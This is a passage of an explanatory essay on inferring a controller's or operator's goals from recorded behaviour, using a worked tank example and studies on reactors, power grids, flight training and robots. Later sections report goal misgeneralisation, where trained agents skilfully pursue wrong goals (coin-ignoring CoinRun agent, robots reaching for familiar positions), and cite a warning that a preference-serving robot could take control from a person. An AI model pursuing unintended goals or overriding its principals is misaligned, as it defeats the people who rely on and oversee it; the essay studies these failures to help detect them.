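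The method also needs a common scale for the candidates, which the record of an optimal operator doesn't provide. Multiplying the fourth cost by 100 leaves its best gain at 1.6 but makes any departure from that gain look 100 times worse. Lazzati and Metelli restrict all rewards to values between 0 and 1, but this doesn't reveal how much the operator cares.

### Watching the same operator on a different plant

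A record from the fouled valve would help far more than a longer record from the clean one. If the same operator used a gain of 0.91 there, only the first of the four cost functions in the table would fit. A gain of 1.6 would point to the fourth. Skalse and Abate credit Cao and others with showing in 2021 that combining information from several environments can narrow down the reward in this way.

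If the cost is quadratic in the temperature and the valve move, data from two valve strengths are enough to determine it up to scale. Many plants may already have suitable data, because valves foul gradually, maintenance crews clean them, and the data historian stores what the operator did before and after.

But the change to the plant must alter how the operator's moves affect the process, so that cost functions that used to lead to the same moves now lead to different ones. Changing the tank's setpoint does not do this. Whether the target is 80 or 90 degrees, one point of valve opening adds half a degree, and all four cost functions give a gain of 0.8. Larger or more frequent disturbances don't help either, as long as they still average to zero.

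The operator's goal must also be the same in both records. If the plant makes a cheap product with the old valve and a delicate one with the new valve, a change in the operator's gain could be a response to the product rather than the valve. The operator must also know about the fouling. An operator who hadn't noticed it might keep a gain of 0.8, and would then look like someone whose only aim was to repeat the same moves.

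Even if all these conditions hold, the evidence may be weak. When the temperature is 5 degrees too high, gains of 0.91 and 0.82 produce valve openings that differ by about 0.4 points. Near the setpoint, the difference is too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation in the operator's moves.

Other kinds of evidence can also narrow the set of possible rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources of data narrow it further together than either does alone, provided that each rules out some rewards that the other allows. However, most of the sources they examined leave similar questions open when they all come from the same plant.

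### What industrial projects have tested

Several companies and research groups have used inverse reinforcement learning to infer experts' preferences from their work. Skalse and Abate point out that the inferred preferences don't have to be the true ones if the aim is only to imitate someone, as long as they help the imitation. They do have to be true if the aim is to understand what the person wants.

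#### A reactor with two setpoints

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Purely Data-Driven Multi-Mode Process Controllers Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked with a simulated reactor in which a chemical reaction gave off heat. The controller adjusted a coolant valve to hold the temperature at its setpoint. The reactor had two modes: in one, the setpoint rose from 88°C to 90°C, and in the other, it fell from 88°C to 86°C.

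The record contained 2,112 runs of 50 minutes each, with a reading every 10 seconds. The "expert" was a well-tuned automatic controller that responded to the current and accumulated temperature error. It followed its formula without weighing costs, so the study had no stated goal to compare with the inferred reward.

The study used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains two networks against each other. One network controls the reactor, and the other learns to distinguish the controller's runs from the expert's. The reward function is part of this second network. As the controller's runs become harder to distinguish from the expert's, the reward comes to favour what the expert did.

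The trained controller imitated the expert well in both modes. Lin and colleagues show this with curves of temperature and valve position, but report no numerical error or check of the reward. They suggest using the controller as a starting point for other modes, but their results cover only the two it was trained on.

Two valve strengths help to pin down the reward in the tank because the theory requires one goal to explain both records. The reactor's two modes do not provide that extra information, because the method lets the reward depend on the mode and so can explain each setpoint with a different goal. The two setpoints are also only 4 degrees apart, so the reactor may respond to its coolant in much the same way at both.

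#### Unspoken rules in a broadcaster's schedule

The Japanese technology company NEC calls its version "intention learning". In *Intention Learning Technology Imitates the Expert Decision-Making Process*, Eto, Suzuki and colleagues define an intention as the weights an expert places on different aims. Their program starts with a guess at the weights, finds the best decisions for them, compares those decisions with the expert's and adjusts the weights. To keep the result readable, it uses several simple formulas and learns rules for switching between them. It also estimates the best decisions from extra sample data, because solving the whole problem in every round takes a lot of computing.

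They tested this on television advertising, using a station's past schedules as the record. The aims included using the available airtime well and reaching enough viewers. The program's schedules were closer to the station's actual ones than those produced by two standard optimisation methods. NEC's *Learning and modeling the intentions of experts to reproduce advanced decision-making* (2019) reports that in a year of trials the system scheduled as well as experienced staff. Both results are about the schedules, and neither shows that the program found the weights the schedulers actually used.

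That may be all the station needs for next month's schedule, since the job will be much the same. It matters more for another purpose NEC describes, passing on the intentions of retiring experts. The company names large plants as a possible future use.

NEC also says that interviews miss much of what experts know, especially the conditions they avoid without thinking. Its program is meant to learn these constraints from the experts' behaviour, along with their aims. One such constraint in advertising is that insecticide commercials don't run during cooking programmes.

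The absence of an action from the record is good evidence of a constraint only if the action would otherwise have happened. Suppose that, without any rule, one insecticide commercial in 20 would air during a cooking programme. The chance of finding none among 100 commercials is then 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so a rule is the likely explanation. In the tank's log, the operator never closes the valve by more than 4 points. This might be a safety limit, but the tank was also never more than 5 degrees too hot, so the operator's rule of −0.8x never produced a larger move. A learner that treated 4 points as a limit would close the valve too little at 10 degrees, where the operator's rule gives 8 points.

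#### Plant operators and pilots

The work aimed most directly at plant operators comes from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Technology Contributing to Imitation and Know-How Visualization* (Nakagawa, Ono and colleagues, 2022) addresses the non-routine jobs that operators still do by hand, which depend heavily on individual knowledge and skill. The method, developed with Chiba University, learns the expert's operations and displays the results visually so that people can "surmise" the know-how behind them, which is a fair description of what an inferred reward allows. The abstract reports no data or test figures.

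The company's later work on flight training shows what such a test can involve. For *Aircraft Operation Support by Learning Expert Know-how* (2024), Hazui, Beppu and colleagues recorded an expert making one landing in the flight simulator X-Plane 11, with a headwind that started during the descent. The system received the instrument readings and the runway's shape as seen through the cockpit window. Pilots use that shape to judge height and distance. The system used AIRL to learn both the controls and the reward.

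After 207 training runs, which took just over 17 hours, the system could land the aircraft within the required limits. Like the expert, it eased off the elevator and throttle just after the wind began, then raised the throttle above its original setting to make up for the lost thrust. An earlier attempt with ordinary reinforcement learning had not produced throttle movements like the expert's.

Hazui and colleagues then changed the strength and timing of the wind, and the system still landed successfully, which is impressive for a controller trained on a single expert landing. But this tests the controller and provides little evidence about the reward. Changing the wind mostly changes the disturbance, and in the tank all four costs lead to the same response to a new disturbance. A harder test would be to change how the aircraft responds to its controls, train a new controller on the inferred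 reward, and see whether it flies as the expert would.

Such a test would matter because the researchers want to show trainees what the expert is aiming for. Their prototype marks the trainee's and the expert's positions on a heat map of how valuable different flight conditions are. These values include the rewards expected later in the flight, and potential shaping can change them without changing the recommended controls.

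The maps for the tank could look very different depending on the cost used. When the tank is 5 degrees too hot, the total future cost is 67 under the first cost in the table and 17 under the second. Under the third, it is zero at every temperature, because following the operator's rule incurs no cost wherever the tank starts. A trainee would see a strong reason to return to the setpoint on the first map, but the third map would be blank, even though the valve move recommended beside it would be the same.

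## How can a mistake be told apart from a preference?

So far, the tank's operator has made the best moves for whatever they wanted, apart from random slips. Suppose a new operator takes over, and the log shows u = −0.4x, half the old gain. If this operator also makes the best moves for what they want, the calculation from the last section gives a cost of 0.2x² + u² per step. The old operator's cost was (16/15)x² + u², so the new one seems to mind valve wear about five times as much, relative to temperature errors.

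But the new operator may want the same thing as the old one and be wrong about how strongly the valve affects the temperature. An operator who thinks each point of opening adds 2.125 degrees, 4.25 times the true figure, would also choose a gain of 0.4, because small moves would seem to be enough.

| Operator | Cost per step | Believed effect of one point | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old operator | (16/15)x² + u² | 0.5 degrees | 0.8 |
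| New operator, protecting the valve | 0.2x² + u² | 0.5 degrees | 0.4 |
| New operator, mistaken about the valve | (16/15)x² + u² | 2.125 degrees | 0.4 |

When the tank is 5 degrees too hot, either version of the new operator closes the valve by 2 points, and the temperature falls by 1 degree. The mistaken one expected a fall of 4.25 degrees and may blame a batch of warm feed for the difference. The log doesn't record what either version expected, so more months of data won't distinguish the two unless the mistaken operator learns from these surprises and the gain starts to change.

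An engineer who builds a controller from this log has to choose between copying the operator's gain of 0.4 and raising it to 0.8. By the operator's own standard, copying it makes each recovery 28% worse than necessary if the low gain is a mistake, while raising it makes each recovery 31% worse if the operator is protecting the valve.

### Any goal fits the right kind of mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat this as a general problem. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's wants into actions, including the person's biases and errors. A planner takes a reward function and returns a policy:

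policy = planner(reward)

A log can at best reveal how a person behaves. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner knows even more: the person's full policy, which is what they would do in every possible situation. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy.

The proof simply uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy. For the tank, the claim that the operator wants the liquid to boil fits the log perfectly if we also assume the operator moves the valve by −0.4x regardless of what they want.

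This matters because no policy, however cautious, does reasonably well under every possible goal. A policy's regret is how far its result falls short of the best possible one. For any reward function and its exact opposite, whatever brings a policy closer to the best result under one brings it closer to the worst under the other. Its two regrets therefore always add up to the full distance between best and worst, and at least one of them must be half that distance or more. A machine that can't rule out either goal thus risks at least half of the largest loss it could cause.

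The last section's remedy for ambiguous goals was to watch the same operator on a different valve. Suppose the owner fits the valve that is half as strong and tells the operator so. An operator who is protecting the valve would raise their gain slightly, to 0.42. A mistaken operator who halves their estimate of the valve's strength, to about 1.06 degrees per point, would raise it to 0.61, but one who barely adjusts the estimate, from 2.125 to 1.97, would also end up at 0.42. The second valve therefore separates the two explanations only if we assume something about how the mistake carries over to the new valve. Armstrong and Mindermann make the general point that watching someone in more environments resolves the ambiguity for a perfect planner, but not necessarily for an unknown one.

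### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

The boiling explanation is contrived, but that isn't enough reason to reject it. Scientists usually choose the simplest of the theories that fit the same data, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this rule isn't enough to infer people's preferences from their behavior.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Any planner and reward that explain the operator also produce the operator's policy, since a program only has to apply the planner to the reward. The shortest explanation therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. A program for the policy needs only a few extra instructions to produce any of the first three explanations below, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

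| How the operator plans | What the operator wants | The resulting story |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves the valve by −0.4x | Nothing | Pure habit |
| Picks the move with the highest immediate reward | A point for each move of −0.4x, nothing for any other | Moves the valve for its own sake |
| Picks the move with the lowest immediate reward | Loses a point for each move of −0.4x | Hates every move and makes it anyway |
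| The reverse of a sensible planner | The reverse of a sensible goal | Wants a hot or cold tank and a worn valve, and reliably achieves the opposite |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three degenerate. The fourth is more troubling. Reversing both halves of the right explanation, whatever it is, gives another that fits equally well, and the program grows by little more than two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's goal from its opposite.

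The result depends on the programming language, because someone could invent one in which the true explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring short programs for a few basic operations, such as reversing a reward.

They also conjecture that the explanation people would accept is much longer than the degenerate ones. One of their examples is an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to quantify every such effect. It would also have to settle questions on which people disagree, since different cultures explain the same behaviour differently.

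This part of the argument is weak for the tank. "Minimises 0.2x² + u²" is nearly as short as "moves the valve by −0.4x", so a preference for simplicity would hardly count against the first description. The argument is stronger for a real operator who gets tired, keeps a safety margin and overreacts to alarms. The reversed explanation is a problem in both cases.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. If the measure counts a program's running time, degenerate explanations are still among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the first three rows of the table, but not a mixture of them, such as an explanation in which the operator acts purely from habit on hot days and values the move itself on cold ones.

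### What people assume about each other

People constantly tell mistakes from preferences, and they often agree. If a colleague walks into a glass door, for example, everyone assumes it was an accident. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond favoring simple explanations and don't come from observation. They call these normative assumptions. On this view, an engineer only has to give the machine the same assumptions.

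A few ordinary assumptions, none of which come from the log, rule out the rows in the table above. People don't systematically work against their own aims, which rules out the last two rows. They care about what a valve does, not about its position for its own sake, which rules out the second. A paid operator's actions are related to what they are trying to achieve, which rules out the first.

Both explanations remain possible because each describes a sensible person. If the engineer assumes that experienced operators know their own valves, the conclusion is that this operator is protecting the valve. That assumption is usually true, but the engineer doesn't know whether it holds for this operator. A maintenance record would be better evidence. If the operator spent ten years on a tank whose valve really did add about 2 degrees per point, a mistake becomes the more likely explanation.

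So ordinary assumptions can exclude some explanations that the theorem shows the data can't rule out, but these are mostly explanations that nobody held. The difficult cases depend on particular facts about the plant and the operator.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker example in which the same choice fits opposite goals. Alice holds a strong hand that loses only if Bob has one particular pair of cards. That is improbable, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the odds, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that she will lose. Calling makes sense in both cases. If Alice were a computer program, we might be able to read in its code whether it calculates the odds or studies Bob's behaviour. Even then, we would have to trust that a variable labelled "chance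 of winning" really represents that, and human brains have no such labels.

The distinction also affects how much authority a machine should have. Treating an operator's caution as a preference is a reason for the controller to respect it, but treating it as a mistake is a reason to overrule it. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot trying to serve an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from that person.

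### A slightly wrong model of the operator

In practice, engineers assume a particular planner, such as the maximum-entropy model of occasional slips, and hope it is close enough. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises two results on what happens when such an assumption is wrong.

Skalse and Abate showed in 2022 that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to a wrong reward function. Suppose an engineer assumes that a person's errors are random in the maximum-entropy sense. Even with unlimited data, the inferred reward leads to the right policy only if the person makes the best move more often than any other. The operator who misjudges the valve doesn't meet this condition, because when the tank is 5 degrees too hot, their most common move is 2 points and the best move for their goal is 4. A longer log would not correct the inferred reward,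 but would make it appear more certain.

Hong and colleagues showed in 2023 that when actions are continuous, as valve positions are, even a tiny error in the model of behaviour can cause an almost unlimited error in the inferred reward. Something similar happens with the tank near a gain of 2, where the operator removes the whole deviation at once. Suppose an operator intends a gain of 1.9, which is best for a cost of about 72x² + u², but always moves the valve 4% further than intended. The logged gain is then 1.976, and an engineer who assumes that the operator makes the best moves will infer a cost of about 325x² + u², which puts 4.5 times as much weight on temperature. At a gain of 0.4, the same 4% error would change the inferred weight by only 9%.

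The wrong weight may do little harm to the controller. On the original valve, the controller would still reproduce the gain of 1.976. On the half-strength valve, its gain would be 3.82 instead of 3.37, which raises the true cost of each recovery by only 1.5%.

### Inferring beliefs as well as wants

Economists have studied the same problem for decades because they want to predict how people will respond to a new tax or price. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews both literatures. It describes a decision-maker by a reward function, a discount on future rewards, and beliefs about what each action will lead to.

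An operator's behaviour provides too few numbers to determine both what the operator wants and what they believe. Suppose we divide the tank's temperatures into 10 levels and allow 5 valve moves. A policy gives the probability of each move at each level, and since the probabilities at a level add up to 1, it has 40 independent numbers. By Rawat and Rust's count, describing the operator's wants and beliefs takes 541: one discount factor, 40 rewards, and 500 beliefs about how likely each level is to follow each move at each level.

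The usual solution is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the facts. The engineer can then measure how the valve really behaves and infer only the operator's preferences. For our new operator, this means assuming in advance that there was no mistake. Engineers can easily make this assumption without noticing because, as Rawat and Rust point out, methods that skip estimating how the process works and learn directly from recorded transitions depend on it implicitly. They include an application of AIRL, the method used for the two-setpoint reactor and the flight-training system, among these methods.

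Behaviour can also reveal what people believe, if what they want is known. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study of professional tennis players by Anderson and others, who assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some further restrictions, this let them infer what the servers believed about their chances when serving in each direction. They concluded that the players fell short of the best strategy because their beliefs were distorted.

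A plant may have a bonus scheme, which gives some evidence of what the operator is trying to achieve. If the tank's operator were paid strictly according to (16/15)x² + u², a gain of 0.4 would suggest a mistake about the valve. The inference fails if the operator also cares about something outside the scheme, such as avoiding the effort of calling maintenance.

A third possibility is that the operator wants the right thing and understands how the valve behaves but can't work out the best move. Rawat and Rust say there has been relatively little work on distinguishing this from false beliefs.

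### Beliefs about conditions nobody has tried

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how much we could infer about an agent's choices in new conditions from its behaviour in present ones. It assumes that the agent makes the best choices, that its beliefs about present conditions are correct, and that we can observe how well each outcome serves its goal. The paper is about AI systems, not human operators.

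Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. It has learned exactly how patients with each level of blood pressure fare on each treatment. Doctors want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs that agree with every past record. Under the first, 80% of the new patients would recover on B and 20% on A. Under the second, 40% would recover on B and 80% on A. The system's past behaviour doesn't show which set of beliefs it has, so nobody can predict which treatment it will choose.

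Sometimes a prediction is possible. Patients who already had that blood pressure aren't affected by fixing it, so the records show how they would do. The others could, in the worst case, all recover on A and none on B. The system is certain to reject A if B still comes out ahead in that worst case, which happens when

share with that blood pressure who recover on B + share with that blood pressure who don't recover on A > 1

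Both shares are fractions of all the patients given that treatment. In the example, they are 0.4 and 0.2, so the test fails. If most patients already had that blood pressure and the shares were 0.8 and 0.7, an observer could rule out treatment A. Ruling out one dangerous action may be enough for a safety engineer.

The guarantee is weaker under weaker assumptions. If the system can predict only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, its past behaviour rules out nothing. The same is true if its real goal may be unrelated to the outcome we measure. If the goal and the outcome are closely related, its behaviour still gives some information. In the medical example, B's recovery rate can be at most 40 percentage points below A's, or 64 points if only 90% of recovered patients count as successes under the system's goal.

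An engineer who has only a plant log is usually at the unhelpful end of this range, because the log records temperatures and valve moves but not how satisfied the operator was with them.

### Learning from jobs with known goals

One remedy is to record how operators behave on tasks whose goals are already known. The machine can then learn how operators act when they have a particular goal, and use this to infer the goal from their behaviour when it is unknown.

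Schwarzer and colleagues tell mistakes from preferences without a model of the person. Their training data cover many tasks, each with recordings of behaviour and a separate sample of situations labelled with their true rewards. One neural network summarises the task from the recordings, and another uses that summary to predict the reward in a given situation. For a new task, the system needs only the recordings, and it can then train a controller on the predicted rewards.

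They tested this on a simulated robot arm, with scripted demonstrators that behaved badly in several ways, such as moving at random much of the time or reaching for the mirror image of the goal. The mirrored demonstrators resemble the case in the last row of the table of absurd explanations, since they reliably go to the wrong place. Given examples with known goals, the network easily learns that the goal is on the opposite side, a correction that methods assuming sensible demonstrations can't make.

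In the hardest test, the arm circled a wrong position. The table gives the share of the initial distance to the goal that the trained controller closed, averaged over 30 trials. Each task had 100 demonstrations.

| Training data | Reaching a point | Picking up and placing an object |
|---|---|---|
| 80 tasks, 100 labelled situations each | 50% | 2% |
| 80 tasks, 10,000 labelled situations each | 81% | 50% |
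| 1,280 tasks, 100 labelled situations each | 86% | 61% |
| 1,280 tasks, 10,000 labelled situations each | 93% | 78% |
| Controller trained on the true reward | 96% | 90% |

Behaviour cloning and two other imitation methods finished no closer to the goal than they started. The new method also worked when demonstrators only gestured towards where an object should go, without picking it up. Controllers trained on the rewards it inferred from these gestures closed 82% of the distance to the goal.

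Most failures came from gaps in the labelled situations. Where there were no labels, the network sometimes wrongly predicted high rewards, and the controller steered towards those situations.

Schwarzer and colleagues also prove that with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the method makes the best possible use of the behaviour it is given. The proof assumes that the behaviour in use comes from the same source as the behaviour in training, so it does not cover a network trained on one operator's mistakes and applied to another's.

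For the tank, we could tell our two explanations apart if we knew the operator's goals. In a simulator exercise, the owner could tell the operator exactly how the session will be scored, then record the gain the operator chooses.

| Announced cost per step | Gain if the operator knows the valve | Gain if the operator thinks it is 4.25 times as strong |
|---|---|---|
| (16/15)x² + u² | 0.8 | 0.4 |
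| 0.2x² + u² | 0.4 | 0.28 |

The simulated valve would have to feel like the real one, or the operator might learn its strength during the exercise and stop making the mistake. The operator would also have to pursue the announced score. An operator who has spent twenty years sparing valves may keep sparing them despite the instructions, and would then appear to be misjudging the valve.

### Asking and telling

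The engineer could ask the operator, "How far will the temperature fall if you close the valve by 2 points?" One explanation predicts an answer of 1 degree, and the other predicts more than 4. This is easier than asking what the operator wants, because the engineer can check the answer against the plant.

The operator's answer may not match what they act on. Like Bratko's students, who couldn't write down their own skill, an operator may quote the manual's figure while acting on a different sense of the valve's strength. A better test is to tell the operator the valve's true strength and keep recording. If the gain then rises towards 0.8, they were probably mistaken. If it stays at 0.4, they may be protecting the valve, they may not have believed what they were told, or the habit may be hard to change.

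Asking people what they want is less dependable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 experiment in which Slovic and Tversky asked people to make choices in a well-known puzzle about risk, then argued for one of the answers. Some participants changed their minds, but it isn't clear whether the argument corrected a mistake or changed a preference. In other research, the order of the questions affected what people said about their values. An engineer who shows an operator a fast recovery and asks, "Isn't this better?" may get agreement without learning much about what the operator prefers.

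### Is the operator working or teaching?

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell and others proposed in 2016, treats the operator and the machine as partners, whereas the methods above treat the operator as someone to observe. The operator knows the goal and the machine has to learn it. Schwarzer and colleagues describe this line of work as studying demonstrations chosen for how informative they are to the learner instead of how much reward they earn. The partners can also take turns, so that the operator sees what the machine has learned and chooses the next demonstration accordingly.

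Operators may control a process differently when they are teaching than when they are doing routine work. Suppose the old operator, whose normal gain is 0.8, is teaching a machine that has not yet learned how much temperature matters. At 5 degrees too hot, they might close the valve by 6 points instead of 4 to make the lesson clear. A machine that treats this as routine work infers a gain of 1.2 and a cost function of 3.6x² + u², which weights temperature more than three times as heavily as the operator does. If it then runs the tank at that gain, the cost of each recovery is about 12% higher than at a gain of 0.8, measured by the operator's own cost function.

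The opposite error is just as easy. Suppose the machine is programmed to correct for a teacher who exaggerates by half, but the operator is only doing their job. The machine divides the observed gain of 0.8 by 1.5 and gets 0.53. The inferred concern for temperature is then about a third of the true one, and each recovery is about 10% worse when measured by the operator's true preferences.

These losses are small, but larger ones can come from misreading what the operator didn't do, or did on purpose. A machine that treats years of routine logs as lessons could infer that it must never touch any control the operator didn't happen to need. Conversely, an operator might deliberately heat the tank by 5 degrees to show how to bring the temperature back down. A machine that treats this lesson as routine work would infer that the operator wanted the tank hot and then changed their mind.

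The process historian stores both kinds of operating period in the same form. The operator knows at the time which kind it is, so labeling each demonstration "demonstration" in the log would remove the need to infer it later.

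## How can unintended goals be found before the system takes over?

The tank's owner may never learn exactly what the operator wanted, but still has to decide whether to let the copy control the valve. The easiest check is to keep some recordings out of training and count how often the copy's moves match the operator's in them, much as NTT validated its plant software. A high score shows that the copy has learned the operator's moves in the conditions the operator met. But a copy with the wrong goal scores just as well if that goal calls for the same moves as the right one in those conditions.

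Suppose the tank has a second thermometer, on its outlet pipe, and the two thermometers agreed throughout the recordings. The operator watched the one in the tank, but the copy learned to use the one on the pipe:

u = −0.8 × (pipe temperature − setpoint)

This copy matches the operator perfectly on every recording, including those kept out of training. Then the pipe loses its insulation, and its thermometer reads 3 degrees lower than the tank's. The tank's equation becomes

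x' = x − 0.4(x − 3) = 0.6x + 1.2

and the tank settles at 3 degrees too hot. After any disturbance, the copy still closes 40% of the gap at each step, so it is as skilful as before. But it now keeps the pipe at the setpoint instead of the tank.

### A power grid and a score of 76%

Agreement can also make a copy look worse than it is. In *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*, De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024) trained copies to prevent overloads in a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 power lines. The researchers worked at Radboud University and TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid.

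The main expert was a program that simulated every allowed way of rewiring a substation when the load on any line reached 97% of its limit. It discarded the options that would overload a line, then chose the one that would leave the grid best able to cope with losing another line. Some of the training data came from a simpler program that only minimised the highest load.

On the test recordings, the copies chose the expert's action 76.4% of the time. That figure excludes the quiet periods when the expert had no reason to act, and including them would have raised it. The researchers then let the copies run the grid and counted the days they completed without a failure.

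| Controller | All lines working at the start | Random outages |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 59.80% | 46.57% |
| Expert program | 100% | 92.39% |
| Copy alone | 96.27% | 86.33% |
| Copy, with each action checked in simulation | 98.95% | 89.62% |
| The same, with the expert taking over at high loads | 99.97% | 95.17% |

(During an outage, the simpler program stood in for the expert.)

The copy disagreed with the expert almost a quarter of the time but failed on fewer than 4% of ordinary days. Many disagreements came in situations where the expert had taken different actions on nearly identical readings. De Jong and colleagues suspect the expert's simulations used forecasts the copy never received. The copy also chose rare actions less often than the expert. The researchers suggest this may have helped the combined controllers beat the expert during outages, because common actions tend to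 work in many conditions.

The score also didn't reveal the few disagreements that mattered most. Occasionally the copy lost a whole day through a single bad action. The researchers added a check that replaced the copy's action with no action if the simulator predicted that it would create or worsen an overload. This cut failures on ordinary days from 3.7% to about 1%.

The check was easy to design because the expert's purpose was explicit in its program. A human dispatcher might also care about wear on the switches, and neither the agreement score nor the number of completed days would reveal that concern.

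### The coin at the end of the level

The copy that looks after the pipe is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add in *Goal Misgeneralization* that the system must still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new conditions. They count a system as having a goal if its behaviour fits one, even if nothing inside the system represents that goal.

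*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this problem. The agents learned by trial and error from a reward, not by imitation. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers placed it at random, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right end of the level.

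In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with their own scoring method. Their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. But a policy that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, so most of the agent's successes were probably accidental.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem in Langosco and colleagues' experiment. A few periods in which the two thermometers disagree may also be enough in a plant log, as long as the learner gives those periods enough weight.

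A test can show that a system learned the wrong goal without showing which goal it learned. The CoinRun agent might have been trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end. To find out which, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the network that estimated future reward during training gave its highest values at the wall, so anyone who inspected only that network would have guessed the wrong goal.

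Following a demonstrator can itself become the unintended goal. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, alongside an expert program that knew the order. When they replaced the expert with a program that used a wrong order, the agent kept following it, even though it could observe the penalties. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which was a loss of competence rather than goal misgeneralisation.

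Unintended goals can also persist through further training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects in small mazes, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then gave every agent 276 choices between pairs of objects. The choices were fairly consistent, and a preference learned in the first stage often remained after the second. Engineers who train a system to imitate an operator and then refine it with reinforcement learning may face the same problem, although both stages in this study used reinforcement learning.

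### Robots that repeat a familiar job

More recent evidence comes from robots trained by imitation. Vision-language-action models learn from demonstrations to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models that succeeded more than 90% of the time on a standard set of simulated tasks. Their success rates fell to zero or nearly zero in many tests where the researchers moved the objects or changed the task. When they removed a bottle, the robot still reached for the place where it had been and closed its gripper.

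Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, corrected a fault in how that benchmark delivered instructions, then examined what the robots did when they failed. In 381 simulated tests of one model, 69% of runs followed a familiar behaviour from training, 27% followed or nearly followed the changed requirement, and 4% were incoherent. In nine tests, the researchers swapped two objects and shifted them slightly. Each time, the arm adjusted to the shift but reached for the object in the familiar place instead of the one named in the instruction.

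This is close to goal misgeneralisation, since the arm skilfully reached for the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues also found evidence that the internal state guiding the model's movements helps to select the target. When they replaced this state with one computed for a different task, the arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of 200 runs without the replacement, although it never completed the other task.

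They also trained a real robot arm on 400 demonstrations, recorded either in one layout or across four that required different movements for the same instruction.

| Test | One layout | Four layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar layout | 40 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Reworded instruction | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Object in a new position | 3 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| Objects swapped | 4 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

(For the swap test, the four-layout method used separate models whose training left out an overlapping layout.)

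The first two tests alone would have made the one-layout copy look excellent. When only the instruction is reworded, a copy can pass by repeating the familiar movement, but that movement is wrong once the object is somewhere else.

The four-layout method also trained on matching pairs of demonstrations together. Without that pairing, the varied demonstrations raised success with new positions to 30 of 40. In simulation, even with all the original demonstrations instead of a quarter of them, every result for swapped objects or changed tasks was at least 34 percentage points below the result for familiar ones.

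Variation helps only if the copy can detect what has changed. In an early simulation, the researchers mirrored some scenes from front to back. The mirrored scenes required different movements, but their main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the picture, and success on the familiar tasks fell from 94% to 24%. In a plant, adding examples of an operator responding to a noisy pump could likewise make a copy without a microphone perform worse.

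### A sequence of tests

An engineer can begin with tests that put nothing at risk and move to the real plant only after the copy passes them.

| Test | What it can expose |
|---|---|
| Closed-loop simulation | Small errors that grow, and slow or unstable control |
| Breaking correlations between signals | A goal that only coincided with the operator's |
| Altering one input at a time | Reliance on the wrong signal |
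| Changed equipment | Moves that no longer serve their purpose |
| Rare faults | Missing recoveries and dangerous responses |
| Advice-only running | Information missing from the log or simulator |
| Limited authority | Problems that appear only when the copy's moves affect the real plant |

Closed-loop simulations should run longer than the recordings. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present and collecting shields was useful. Testing it on games of the same length would have missed a fault that appeared in games of 200 steps. The agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer of the apples it was rewarded for.

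A simulator built from the tank's log would probably keep the two thermometers equal, so the copy that controls the pipe's temperature instead of the tank's would pass even a very long run. The engineer has to make the readings differ, for example by making the simulated pipe 3 degrees cooler than the tank. A poor result could mean either a wrong goal or a lack of skill. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) distinguishes the two by also testing the system where the intended goal and the suspected wrong goal coincide, and by measuring how well it achieves the wrong one. The tank's copy does well when the thermometers agree and brings the pipe exactly to the setpoint when they differ, so the problem is its goal.

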